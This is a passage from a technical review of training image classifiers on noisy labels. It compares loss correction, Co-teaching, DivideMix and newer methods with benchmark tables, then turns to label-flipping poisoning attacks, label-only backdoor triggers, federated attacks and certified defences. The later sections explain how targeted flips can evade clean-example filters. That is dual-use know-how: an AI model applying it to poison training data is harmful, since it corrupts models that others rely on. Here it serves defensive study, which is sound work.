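A separate comparison of linear classifiers on pretrained features better isolates the effect of the correction. Forward correction with the true matrix improved accuracy, especially at high flip rates, and greatly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Feng and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to inputs whose most common noisy label is wrong. This can explain the gain under flips between chosen classes, but symmetric flips create no such inputs, so any gain under them must come from the limits of the linear classifier or the finite sample.

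### A bad estimate or overfitting

Which explanation fits better depends on the type of flip. Overfitting is the better explanation under symmetric flips. The matrix then has a single unknown rate, and the right class remains the most common label at every input even if that rate is ignored. Forward correction with the true matrix still falls well short of other methods, and it improves when a loss floor or fixed features limit memorisation.

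When flips are concentrated and their rate is near or above 50%, loss correction depends most on a good estimate of the noise matrix. In the 2017 tests on CIFAR-100, changing only the matrix moved accuracy by more than 50 points. Zhang and Sabuncu's test with 40% pair flips on CIFAR-100 supports this, since forward correction with the true matrix did far better than cross-entropy. Feng and colleagues' claim that the failure of loss correction is not fundamentally an estimation problem is therefore too strong for this kind of noise. Their CIFAR experiments used symmetric flips, flips between similar classes, and groups of images with different random matrices, but no pair flipping across all classes.

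The two problems can also occur one after the other in a single training run. With 45% pair flips, a wrong matrix can attach the wrong names to the classes from the start, while the true matrix should give a high early peak in accuracy. If a large network then trains long enough to memorise its labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 should fall to about 55%, minus the network's ordinary errors, according to the proof. None of these studies tested this.

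## Experiments on picking out the clean examples

Loss correction trains on every example and adjusts the loss for the flips. The other main approach selects the examples whose labels are probably right and trains on those. It does not need the transition matrix, though many versions require a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. Selecting the right examples is difficult because the network used to do it has also learned from the flipped labels.

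### Small-loss selection

A network learns the general pattern before it memorises individual labels, so early in training it recognises most cats, including the mislabelled ones. If it gives a cat picture a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the loss is 0.22 when the label is "cat" and 3.0 when the label is "dog". Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest losses.

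MentorNet (2018) uses a second network, trained beforehand, to choose examples for the first. When there is no clean data to train the second network, it uses a fixed rule instead. This "self-paced" version is small-loss selection with a single network. Han and colleagues point out that its errors accumulate. Once the network selects a mislabelled picture and trains on it, the picture's loss falls, so the network is more likely to select it again.

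Decoupling (2017) trains two networks and updates them only on examples where their predictions differ. This rule does not depend on whether a label is correct, and random flips affect the disputed examples as well as the others. In Han and colleagues' MNIST tests, the examples it selected had no larger share of clean labels than the whole dataset.

### Co-teaching

Co-teaching combines the small-loss rule with two networks that start from different random weights. For each batch of 128 examples:

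1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
2. Each network picks the share R of the batch on which its own loss is smallest.
3. Each network takes a training step on the examples that the other one picked.

R starts at 1, falls in equal steps to 1−ε by the tenth epoch, and stays there. At a flip rate of 45%, each network then learns from about 70 of the 128 examples. Using every example at first is safe because memorisation has not begun, but the cut has to be complete before it does. Each network trains on the examples the other picked, which keeps its own mistakes from feeding straight back into it. If network A picks a picture of a cat labelled "dog", B trains on that picture, and B may differ from A in which pictures it treats as mislabelled.

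Han and colleagues set ε to the true flip rate and suggest estimating the rate from validation data when it is unknown. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training.

| Dataset and flips | Decoupling | MentorNet (self-paced) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 58.0% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 48.8% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
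| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 51.5% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 26.1% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.8% | 39.0% | 41.4% |

On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching beats MentorNet by 14 points under pair flips and by three under symmetric flips, so a second network helps most when the mislabelled images in a class all get the same wrong label. But on CIFAR-100, Co-teaching beats the uncorrected network by less than three points under pair flips, compared with 16 under symmetric flips. With 500 images per class and a diagonal margin of 0.10, the networks probably can't learn which label is right before they start to memorise.

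Han and colleagues also varied the share of examples that Co-teaching drops on MNIST, as a multiple of the true flip rate:

| Flips | Half the rate | Three quarters | True rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, 45% | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

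The best setting is to drop more examples than the true noise rate. The ranking by loss is imperfect, so a cutoff at exactly the true rate still lets in some wrong labels, and a stricter one removes more of them. If the cutoff is too strict, as in the last column for the two heavy rates, the networks have too little left to learn from. Dropping too few examples also lowers accuracy, and this is an easy mistake with pair flips because their rate can be underestimated. The agreement method of Chen and colleagues estimates a 45% pair rate as about 30%, and with that estimate Co-teaching would reach between 67% and 78% accuracy on MNIST.

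In *Pumpout*, Han, Niu and colleagues (2018) train the network away from the labels of high-loss examples, rather than just dropping those examples, so that it unlearns any labels it has already begun to fit. They use a reduced step size for this. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method was more accurate than the self-paced MentorNet rule alone.

### Checking labels against held-out predictions

Chen and colleagues avoid using a network to judge labels it has already trained on:

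1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half and use it to predict the classes in the second.
3. Keep the examples in the second half whose label matches the prediction.
4. Swap the halves and repeat with a new network.

How clean the selection is follows from their model of a network that fits all its labels, in which the prediction for a held-out image and its label are two independent draws from the same row of T. Both are right with probability (1−ε)². Both are wrong in the same way with a probability equal to the sum of T_ij² over the wrong classes j, which is ε²/(K−1) for symmetric flipping and ε² for pair flipping. The share of kept labels that are clean is

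- symmetric flipping: (1−ε)² / [(1−ε)² + ε²/(K−1)]
- pair flipping: (1−ε)² / [(1−ε)² + ε²]

For ten classes:

| Flip rate | Clean before filtering | Clean after, symmetric | Clean after, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| 40% | 60% | 95% | 69% |
| 45% | 55% | 93% | 60% |

With 50,000 images and 40% flips, the filter keeps 18,000 clean labels in either case, along with about 900 wrong ones under symmetric flipping and 8,000 under pair flipping. At 45% pair flips, it throws away half the dataset to raise the clean share from 55% to 60%. Chen and colleagues note that, of all class-conditional noise with a given flip rate, symmetric flipping leaves the cleanest selection and pair flipping the dirtiest. This is because a sum of squares is smallest when the errors are spread evenly and largest when they all fall on one class.

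The formulas assume that the network has memorised everything. A network that had learned only the majority pattern would predict "cat" for every clear cat, and the filter would work perfectly under pair flips below 50%. Chen and colleagues reduce memorisation by using a smaller network, with 32 layers instead of 110, and training it for only 50 epochs. The smaller network's selections were cleaner than the formulas predict.

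They also repeat the procedure, each time adding the kept examples to the training half and discarding those with the highest losses. After four rounds at 50% symmetric flips, the selected set contained about 90% of all the clean examples, and about 10% of its labels were wrong. They then train with Co-teaching, starting on the selected examples and adding the rest later. The table gives the final accuracy of 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10. In the last column, all the flipped labels in a class change to the same other class.

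| Method | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Symmetric, 80% | One other class, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | 86.7% | 79.3% | 36.9% | 75.3% |
| MentorNet | 88.4% | 77.1% | 28.9% | 77.3% |
| Co-teaching | 89.1% | 82.1% | 16.2% | 84.6% |
| Cross-validation, then Co-teaching | 89.7% | 84.8% | 52.3% | 86.0% |

Selecting clean examples before Co-teaching helps most at 80% symmetric flips, where Co-teaching alone does worse than Decoupling. At 40% structured flips, selecting first adds only 1.5 points, less than the 2.8-point spread across Co-teaching's five runs.

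A cleaner selection doesn't guarantee a better classifier. *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data* (2026) tests several filters on CIFAR-10 images that people had relabelled, with 40% of the labels wrong. One filter raised the share of correct labels from 60% to 77%, but the classifier trained on its selection reached 51.4% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when trained on all the data. Filters tend to keep easy images, which may not teach a network where the boundaries between classes lie.

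### DivideMix

Co-teaching throws away a suspect picture along with its label. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, keep the picture and drop only the label, which turns the problem into semi-supervised learning, or training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. The method has four steps:

1. Train two networks on all the labels for a warm-up period of 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100.
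2. At each epoch, compute one network's loss on every example and fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses. The probability w that an example belongs to the curve with the lower average is the estimated probability that its label is clean.
3. Remove the labels of examples with w below 0.5, and give the divided dataset to the other network.
4. Train that network on blends of pairs of images. The target for a labelled image is a mixture of its label, with weight w, and the network's own prediction, with weight 1−w. The target for an unlabelled image is the average prediction of both networks.

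Step 4 reduces the influence of wrong labels that get past the filter. Li and colleagues tested this refinement by removing it. The table gives final accuracy. The symmetric rates include random labels that happen to be right, so a 50% rate means that 45% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. The asymmetric flips change 20% of all labels, each to a similar class.

| Dataset and flips | Cross-entropy | DivideMix | DivideMix without refinement |
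|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 82.7% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 57.9% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 26.1% | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 72.3% | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 61.8% | 76.9% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 8.8% | 59.6% | 58.2% |

Refining the labels makes little difference under symmetric flips at these rates, presumably because few wrong labels get past the filter, but it adds six points under asymmetric flips. Li and colleagues explain that the filter is weaker there because the network quickly fits the asymmetric flips during warm-up and becomes overconfident. Nearly all the losses then end up close to zero, and the two bell curves no longer separate clean labels from wrong ones. To spread the losses out again, they add a penalty on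 confident predictions during warm-up. They do this only for asymmetric noise, so the user has to know which kind of flip the dataset contains.

The small-loss rule assumes that wrong labels are hard to fit, and concentrated flips weaken that assumption even before memorisation starts. When 40% of the trucks carry the label "automobile", the wrong label is common enough for the network to learn it as part of the general pattern. In the cross-validation formulas, by contrast, wrong labels survive because two independent errors coincide.

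### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*CA2C*, by Sheng, Sun and colleagues, describes a 2025 method that needs neither a flip rate nor a cutoff. After a warm-up on the noisy labels, two networks supervise each other, and the recorded labels no longer enter the loss. The first network learns that an image belongs to one of the two classes the second rates most probable. The second learns that the image belongs to none of the classes the first rates least probable. This should suit pair flips, because if a network gives cat and dog similarly high probabilities for a picture, both become candidates and the true class stays among them.

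They tested a seven-layer network on CIFAR-100, and took most of the figures for older methods from earlier papers:

| Method | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 80% | Asymmetric, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 35.1% | 4.4% | 27.3% |
| Co-teaching | 43.7% | 15.2% | 28.4% |
| DivideMix | 57.8% | 29.0% | 43.8% |
| CA2C | 68.6% | 41.0% | 65.6% |

Co-teaching gains almost nothing over ordinary training under the asymmetric flips, whereas CA2C scores only three points less than it does at 20% symmetric.

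Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, address a weakness in how DivideMix and its successors mix a label with a prediction. The two weights add up to 1, so giving the label less weight gives the prediction more. But the prediction comes from a network trained on the same labels and may repeat the error. On CIFAR-100 images that people had relabelled, among the examples such a method rated most likely to be clean, the prediction matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but the true class only 74.7% of the time. Fan and Li's add-on, TRACE, rates the label and the prediction separately and gives an example little weight if both look doubtful.

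The table shows their results for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100. ANNE, RoLR and NegScale are other recent methods. The results for methods without TRACE come from published papers.

| Method | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Symmetric, 80% | Pair, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 76.9% | 74.2% | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| ANNE | 80.4% | 78.1% | 73.0% | 66.4% |
| RoLR | 78.6% | 74.6% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
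| RoLR with TRACE | 80.4% | 76.2% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| NegScale | 80.9% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 77.8% |

DivideMix scores 22 points lower at 40% pair flips than at 50% symmetric flips, and ANNE scores 12 points lower. RoLR and NegScale do about equally well on both, so some selection methods can now handle structured flips at this rate. TRACE adds only one or two points to RoLR. On CIFAR-10, the "pair" noise in the same paper is a much easier test because it follows the similar-class pattern and affects only half the classes.

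The paper tests flip rates only up to 40%, where the diagonal margin is 0.20. The margin is half that at the 45% rate used in 2018, and the newer results don't show how these methods would perform at that rate.

Pair flips are mild at 20% but much more harmful at 40%. The nine-layer classifiers in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) score 68.8% on CIFAR-100 with 20% pair flips and 63.7% with 20% symmetric flips. *CARE* (2026) presents a method for datasets in which some classes have far more examples than others. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the method scores 79.4% with 20% pair flips and 70.7% with 40%, compared with 74.1% with 40% symmetric flips.

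### Why scores from different papers don't compare

DivideMix reaches 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 20% symmetric flips in its own paper and 57.8% in the table of Sheng and colleagues. Much of that gap probably comes from the network, which has 18 layers in the DivideMix paper and seven in the other. Co-teaching's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50% symmetric flips rose from 74.0% to 82.1% when Chen and colleagues reran it on a different network with randomly shifted and mirrored images. The gains claimed for many new methods are smaller than that.

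The choice between the best and the final epoch matters for ordinary cross-entropy but hardly at all for DivideMix. At 50% symmetric flips on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report that DivideMix reaches 94.6% test accuracy at its best epoch and 94.4% at the end. Picking the best epoch by test accuracy uses clean labels that a real user wouldn't have, and it inflates the results of the methods that overfit most.

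The same stated noise rate can describe different amounts of noise. On CIFAR-10 with "80%" symmetric noise, DivideMix scores 93.2% when the random labels may include the true class and 79.8% when they may not. In the first case, 72% of the labels are wrong and the diagonal margin is 0.20. In the second, 80% are wrong and the margin is 0.11. On CIFAR-100 the two scores are 60.2% and 60.0%. Dataset names can also be ambiguous. "CIFAR-100N" usually means images relabelled by people, but Sheng and colleagues use "CIFAR100N" for artificial flips.

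Some methods also use clean labels in training. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network on a small clean set, usually the validation set, to adjust the main network's outputs. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) also uses clean data, but compares its method only with others that do. Other papers use validation data only for tuning. Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the weight on DivideMix's unlabelled images from four values, and the chosen weight ranged from 0 to 150 across the tests. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) picks its learning rate on a held-out tenth of the noisy training set, which anyone with a mislabelled dataset could do.

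### When the flips are not random

In all the artificial tests above, the cat pictures mislabelled as dogs are chosen at random. Most pictures that resemble a mislabelled cat therefore still have the right label, and the filters detect the error from the conflict between the labels. An attacker can avoid this conflict by choosing which pictures to mislabel.

Suppose 300 of the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10 are Siamese, and the attacker relabels all of them as dogs. This changes 0.6% of the dataset. No correctly labelled Siamese cat remains, so a network can learn "Siamese means dog" like any other consistent rule. If it does so early, the loss on these pictures becomes small. Co-teaching with the true flip rate would then drop the 0.6% of examples with the highest losses, which would mostly be unusual pictures with correct labels. Exchanging examples between the two networks would not help, because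 both would learn the same rule.

Cross-validation fails in the same way. Each half of the data contains about 150 of the Siamese cats, so a network trained on one half predicts "dog" for those in the other, which matches their wrong label. In the formula for pair flipping, this group has a flip rate of 1, so none of the labels kept from it are clean. DivideMix would blend the wrong label with a prediction that agrees with it.

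Whether the attack works depends on how distinctive the group is. Siamese cats share most of their features with other cats, so a network might at first classify the mislabeled ones as cats. Their loss would then be high, and a filter that acts early enough would catch them. A high score at 45% pair flips doesn't show whether a filter would stop this attack, because in that test every kind of cat still has more correct labels than wrong ones.

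## Attacks that choose which labels to flip

A transition matrix gives the share of cats labeled "dog", but not which cats. An attacker can pick the cats whose flipped labels do the most harm, so tests with random flips predict the damage only if that choice makes little difference.

### Random and chosen flips on support vector machines

Researchers first measured the difference on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The boundary is flat with a linear kernel but can curve around small groups of examples with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel.

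Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and proposed a defence. As *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) explains, the defence assumes that every label flips independently with the same probability. It adjusts the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between examples that the SVM learns from, to account for this probability. More examples then help determine the boundary, so each wrong label has less influence.

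In 2012 Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, compared four ways of choosing the labels to flip:

- at random
- nearest to the boundary first, like a careless labeller who misjudges the hard cases
- furthest from the boundary first, like a malicious labeller
- by optimisation, which looks for flips that have a high loss under the original SVM but a low loss under an SVM trained on them

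There are more than 7×10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, so trying them all to find the best flips is infeasible. Xiao and colleagues abandoned the attempt after a month. Their method alternates between training an SVM on the data with the current flips and choosing new flips based on that SVM, and takes about three seconds.

On an artificial dataset of 100 points, 20 optimised flips raised the error of an RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4%, and on a second such dataset from 5.1% to 40.8%. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error. A further test on ten real datasets measured what share of the labels had to be flipped before the error reached 50%, which is as bad as guessing. The table gives averages over the ten datasets.

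| Labels flipped | Linear, 100 training examples | Linear, 300 | RBF, 100 | RBF, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 68% | 72% | 46% | 67% |
| Random | 40% | 42% | 18% | 32% |
| Furthest first | 30% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Optimised | 30% | 26% | 8% | 13% |

With two classes and unlimited data, random flips do no lasting damage below a rate of 50%. As the training set grows, the share of labels an attacker needs to flip at random moves toward that limit. When the attacker optimises which labels to flip, the share needed falls for linear SVMs and rises by only five percentage points for RBF SVMs. Collecting more data therefore protects mainly against random flips.

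The ratio of random to optimised flips needed to do the same damage varies between datasets and models. With 200 training examples, a linear SVM on a dataset of DNA sequences withstood slightly more optimised flips than random ones (44% against 43%). For an RBF SVM on a dataset of positions from the game Connect Four, it took 18.5% random flips but only 5.3% optimised ones to do the same damage. Xiao and colleagues also attacked the noise-tolerant SVM of Biggio and colleagues, which withstood random flips but still performed badly under optimised ones.

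*BadLabel* (2023) notes that the early label-flipping attacks dealt only with simple models and two classes, and extends them to deep networks with many classes.

### Which examples do the most damage

Flips near the boundary do the least harm, even though those examples are the hardest to classify, because an SVM already tolerates some errors there and a few more shift the boundary only slightly. A group of wrong labels far from the boundary can create a new boundary in a region that clearly belonged to one class.

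Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, found the same pattern with neural networks. They generated two-dimensional points from up to ten overlapping classes, so they knew the exact class probabilities everywhere, and trained on 100 points per class. They made the chance of a flip depend on the point. One rule mostly flipped points where the true class was only slightly more probable than the next most probable class, and another mostly flipped points where that gap was largest. Both changed the label to the most probable wrong class.

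The second rule did the most damage, lowering accuracy markedly at flip rates of only 10% and 20%. Ordinary class-conditional flips did little harm at those rates, even when each class flipped to a single other class. In another test, every point was equally likely to flip, and only the choice of wrong label depended on the point. Accuracy was then indistinguishable from accuracy under class-conditional flips, so the damage comes from which points flip. The gap between input-dependent and class-conditional flips narrowed in tests with more classes.

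A single matrix T is the same whether a given number of flips is spread evenly across a class or concentrated in part of it. Suppose 10% of cats carry the label "dog". The "cat" row of T then reads 90% and 10%, a diagonal margin of 0.80. If the flips are spread evenly, every kind of cat has that margin. If they affect only one sixth of the cats, at a rate of 60%, the margin for that sixth is −0.20 and the network learns to classify those cats as dogs. An accurate description needs a separate matrix for each input, and T is only the average of those matrices.

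However, flips that depend on the input are not always worse. Oyen and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods designed for noisy labels, including Co-teaching and symmetric cross-entropy. For the input-dependent flips, they used image hashes, which are short codes that are similar for images that look alike. They flipped labels according to how close an image's code was to the codes of other classes. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the four methods.

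| Flip rate | Wrong classes used | Class-conditional flips | Input-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | one | 71.6% | 74.3% |
| 40% | two | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| 40% | five | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| 60% | one | 18.1% | 31.6% |
| 60% | two | 55.9% | 44.8% |
| 60% | five | 67.8% | 62.5% |

Input-dependent flips did more harm than class-conditional flips when they were spread over two or five wrong classes, and less when they all went to one. The class-conditional results follow the matrix theory. If flips are split evenly over s wrong classes, the margin reaches zero at a rate of s/(s+1), which is 50% for one class, 67% for two and 83% for five. A rate of 60% is past the limit only with one wrong class, where accuracy collapses. With input-dependent flips, some images stay below that limit even when the average rate is above it. These flips imitate confusion between similar-looking images, so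 the CIFAR-10 results don't measure how much harm an attacker could do by choosing the most damaging flips.

### Relabelling one rare class

An attacker who wants a model to make one particular error may not need to choose examples carefully. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise vehicles from sound, using about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck recordings as cars, which is 0.5% of the dataset. The network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, up from about 0%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

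A matrix T can describe this attack because the 48 flipped recordings were a random sample of the trucks. The training set had about 182 trucks, so 26% of them changed label. The "truck" row of T is therefore 74% "truck" and 26% "car", and the other five rows have no flips. The flip rate for the whole dataset is only 0.5%, which does not reflect how heavily the attack affected trucks.

The theory of random flips doesn't predict such a large effect. The margin in the truck row is 0.48, so a recording that is certainly a truck is still most often labelled "truck". If a recording has probability p of being a truck and is otherwise a car, it is labelled "truck" with probability 0.74p and "car" with probability 1 − 0.74p. "Truck" is then the more common label only if p is above 0.68, instead of 0.50 without flips. For 95.7% of trucks to be classified as cars, almost all of them would need p in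 the narrow range between 0.50 and 0.68. A network that memorised its labels and copied them to similar recordings would misclassify only about 26% of trucks.

Limited data probably accounts for part of the gap. By the estimate based on signal strength, a margin of 0.48 makes 182 trucks worth about 42 correctly labelled ones. The imbalance between classes makes this worse. A sound equally typical of cars and trucks comes from a car about 97% of the time, so the network needs strong evidence before it answers "truck", and it had few truck examples to learn from.

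There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. Flipping 96 labels, more than half of the trucks, gave almost the same result as flipping 48. The largest setting lists 192 flips, which is more than the number of training trucks. The unchanged overall accuracy is hard to explain, since misclassifying nearly all the trucks should lower it by up to 2.6 points if the original network classified them correctly. Dahme tested one network with three random starts, and notes that the small number of trucks partly explains the high success rate.

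The argument about concealment doesn't depend on these figures. If an attack affects only one class, overall accuracy can fall by no more than that class's share of the test data. A check on overall accuracy would therefore miss the complete loss of a rare class, but a table of accuracy by class would show it. Dahme also proposes cryptographic signatures for label files. These would reveal any change made after signing, but not labels that were already wrong.

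### Hidden triggers planted with labels alone

A backdoor is a fault that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Attackers usually plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and changing their labels. Zhao and colleagues list an attack called FLIP, by Jha and colleagues, that needs only the label changes. Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced it on CIFAR-10 in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. With 3% of the labels flipped, the network classified 99.7% of test images from one class as the attacker's chosen class when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

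A transition matrix gives flip probabilities by class, so it can't represent flips that depend on a pattern in the image. Even if all 1,500 flips fell on one class of 5,000 images, 70% of that class's labels would stay correct, a margin of at least 0.40 over any wrong label. Random flips at that rate cause a modest loss of accuracy, roughly like the one Dey and Islam measured, and don't reveal the trigger.

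A defender can remove flipped labels before training, but finding them depends heavily on which network's features are used, and those of a network that has fitted the wrong labels work poorly. Dey and Islam compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, and scored the test by the probability that it ranks a flipped label as more suspicious than a correct one. For an attack that turns dogs into cats, the score was 0.546 with the features of the poisoned network, barely better than chance. It was 0.995 with the same network trained on clean labels, and 0.967 with DINOv2, which never saw the labels.

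This also weakens small-loss selection, which uses a network's loss on its training labels to identify the wrong ones. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the dog-to-cat attack, a loss-based filter would delete 29,393 correctly labelled images out of 50,000. An audit comparing each image's DINOv2 features with the average for each class would delete only 2,082.

Dey and Islam retrained the network on the images that survived this audit. They also tested SPECTRE, an earlier defence that searches the features of the poisoned network for unusual examples. The table shows the results.

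| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images sent to the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

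A network trained on clean labels already sends 6.1% of the triggered dogs to "cat", so the last row slightly overstates the effect of the attack. The audit works better when the two classes are easy to tell apart. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted the images of the first class that could take the second label without looking out of place among their neighbours. The count was zero for truck to deer, where the audit removed the attack completely. For three other pairs it was between 72 and 265, and about a quarter of each attack survived. Only one attacked pair had a count of zero, so the rule needs more tests.

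Finding more flipped labels did not always make the network safer. Another method, Confident Learning, scored slightly higher than the audit at ranking flipped dogs above correct labels, but after the same number of deletions and retraining, it left 67% of the attack in place, against 26% for the audit. When an attacker who knew about the audit chose flips to evade it, the audit found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder check on neighbours' labels found 58.5%.

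### When some participants flip labels

In federated learning, participants called clients train models on their own data, and a server averages the models. The server never sees the labels, so it can't count flips or audit examples. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) studied clients who relabel one class as another while training an image generator that draws whichever class the user asks for.

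If a share α of the clients label all their cats "dog", and the classes are equally common, then cats make up a share

β = α/(1+α)

of the images labelled "dog" across all clients. With five hostile clients out of 50, β is 9%. A client also controls its own training, so it can give the relabelled images extra weight. By the same calculation, a fivefold weight raises β to 33% with no more hostile clients. This power has no counterpart in the matrix of an ordinary dataset, where every label counts once.

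Shah and Ghosh prove that, for small β, the generated dogs move toward real cats in proportion to β, while their distance from real dogs grows only with β². They conclude that the damage grows faster than the signs that would reveal it. Their measurements don't support this at low rates. On CIFAR-10 with β at 9%, the estimated distance from real dogs jumped from 0.5 to 54, half of the highest value they recorded at any rate, and the distance to real cats rose slightly, from 305 to 308. Their server used no defence, such as averaging that discards extreme updates, and a generator may respond differently from a classifier.

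Yang, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied federated training in which clients mislabel data unintentionally. The clients label their data in different ways, so each has its own flip rates. One can still average their matrices into a single T, but no client's data follow it. The clients learn different class boundaries between rounds, and averaging their parameters can produce boundaries that suit none of them. Co-teaching, designed for a single dataset, lost accuracy when they combined it with federated training.

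To solve this, Yang and colleagues have clients exchange the average features of each class as well as the model. Each client then trusts a label only if the image's features are closest to the average for that class. The server gives less weight to averages that differ from earlier ones, which offers some protection against a client that sends false averages. However, Yang and colleagues did not design the method for hostile clients.

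### Random flips as a baseline and as a threat model

There are good reasons to test against random flips first. An attacker can always choose labels at random, so a method's accuracy under 10% random flips is, apart from luck, the most it can guarantee against an attacker who controls 10% of the labels. A method that fails this test can be rejected without testing it against stronger attacks. Random flips are also easy to reproduce and don't depend on the model, whereas the optimised flips of Xiao and colleagues suit one particular kind of classifier. Random flips also describe some attackers well, such as someone who can change a column of labels in bulk but can't see the images.

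We learn much less from passing the test. The SVM results show that an attacker may need a third as many flips as random flipping would, or about the same number, depending on the data and the classifier. The ranking of methods can also change with the type of flipping. Small-loss selection does well under heavy symmetric flipping but would have to discard more than half of CIFAR-10 to stop a trigger planted by flipping 3% of the labels. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, hardly changes when an attacker only wants trucks to be classified as cars. Xiao and colleagues concluded that learning algorithms built on the assumption of random noise "may be too optimistic".

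A more demanding test would keep the number of flips fixed and compare flips made at random, by a labeller who confuses similar examples, and by an attacker who knows the training method. It would report accuracy for each class, and for triggered inputs where those are a concern. Even then, a good score would show only that the attacks tried had failed, since a stronger attack might succeed.

### Guarantees that hold for any choice of labels

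Some defences assume no label-noise matrix and instead prove that an attack flipping up to a fixed number of labels cannot change a prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start by adding random flips of their own. In the simplest version, for two classes, the defender flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier and records its prediction for a given input. The defender repeats this many times with new random flips and takes the majority answer.

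Suppose a share p of the runs answers "cat", and an attacker then flips one training label. Any particular set of labels that the classifier might train on becomes at most (1−q)/q times as likely as before. The share of runs with the other answer, 1−p, can therefore grow by at most that factor for each flip. The answer stays "cat" after any r flips if

(1−p)·((1−q)/q)^r < 1/2

If 99.9% of the runs predict "cat", the prediction withstands any two flips when q is 10% and any seven when q is 30%. More random flips strengthen the guarantee but weaken the classifier. At 30% the two-class margin is 0.40, so by the earlier estimate each classifier needs about six times as much data to match its performance on clean labels. Retraining thousands of times would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use simple linear classifiers on fixed features, for which they can calculate the guarantee without retraining.

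Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into separate parts, train a classifier on each and let them vote. A flipped label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "cat" and 200 vote "dog", an attacker needs at least 250 flips to cause a tie, because each flip can move one vote from "cat" to "dog". On CIFAR-10 that is 0.5% of the labels. Accuracy falls because each classifier gets only 50 labelled images. If only the labels are suspect, every classifier can still learn from all the images without their labels, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

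These guarantees differ from those of loss correction. Loss correction can undo pair flips at a rate of 45%, but only on average, and only with enough data, the right matrix and random flips. It guarantees nothing about a single prediction. A certificate covers one prediction against every possible choice of labels to flip, but usually only for a small number of flips, and it doesn't show that the prediction is correct. If ordinary labelling mistakes have already led most of the classifiers to call a cat a dog, the certificate protects the wrong answer. The 1,500 flips in the trigger attack would also be six times the number covered in the voting example.

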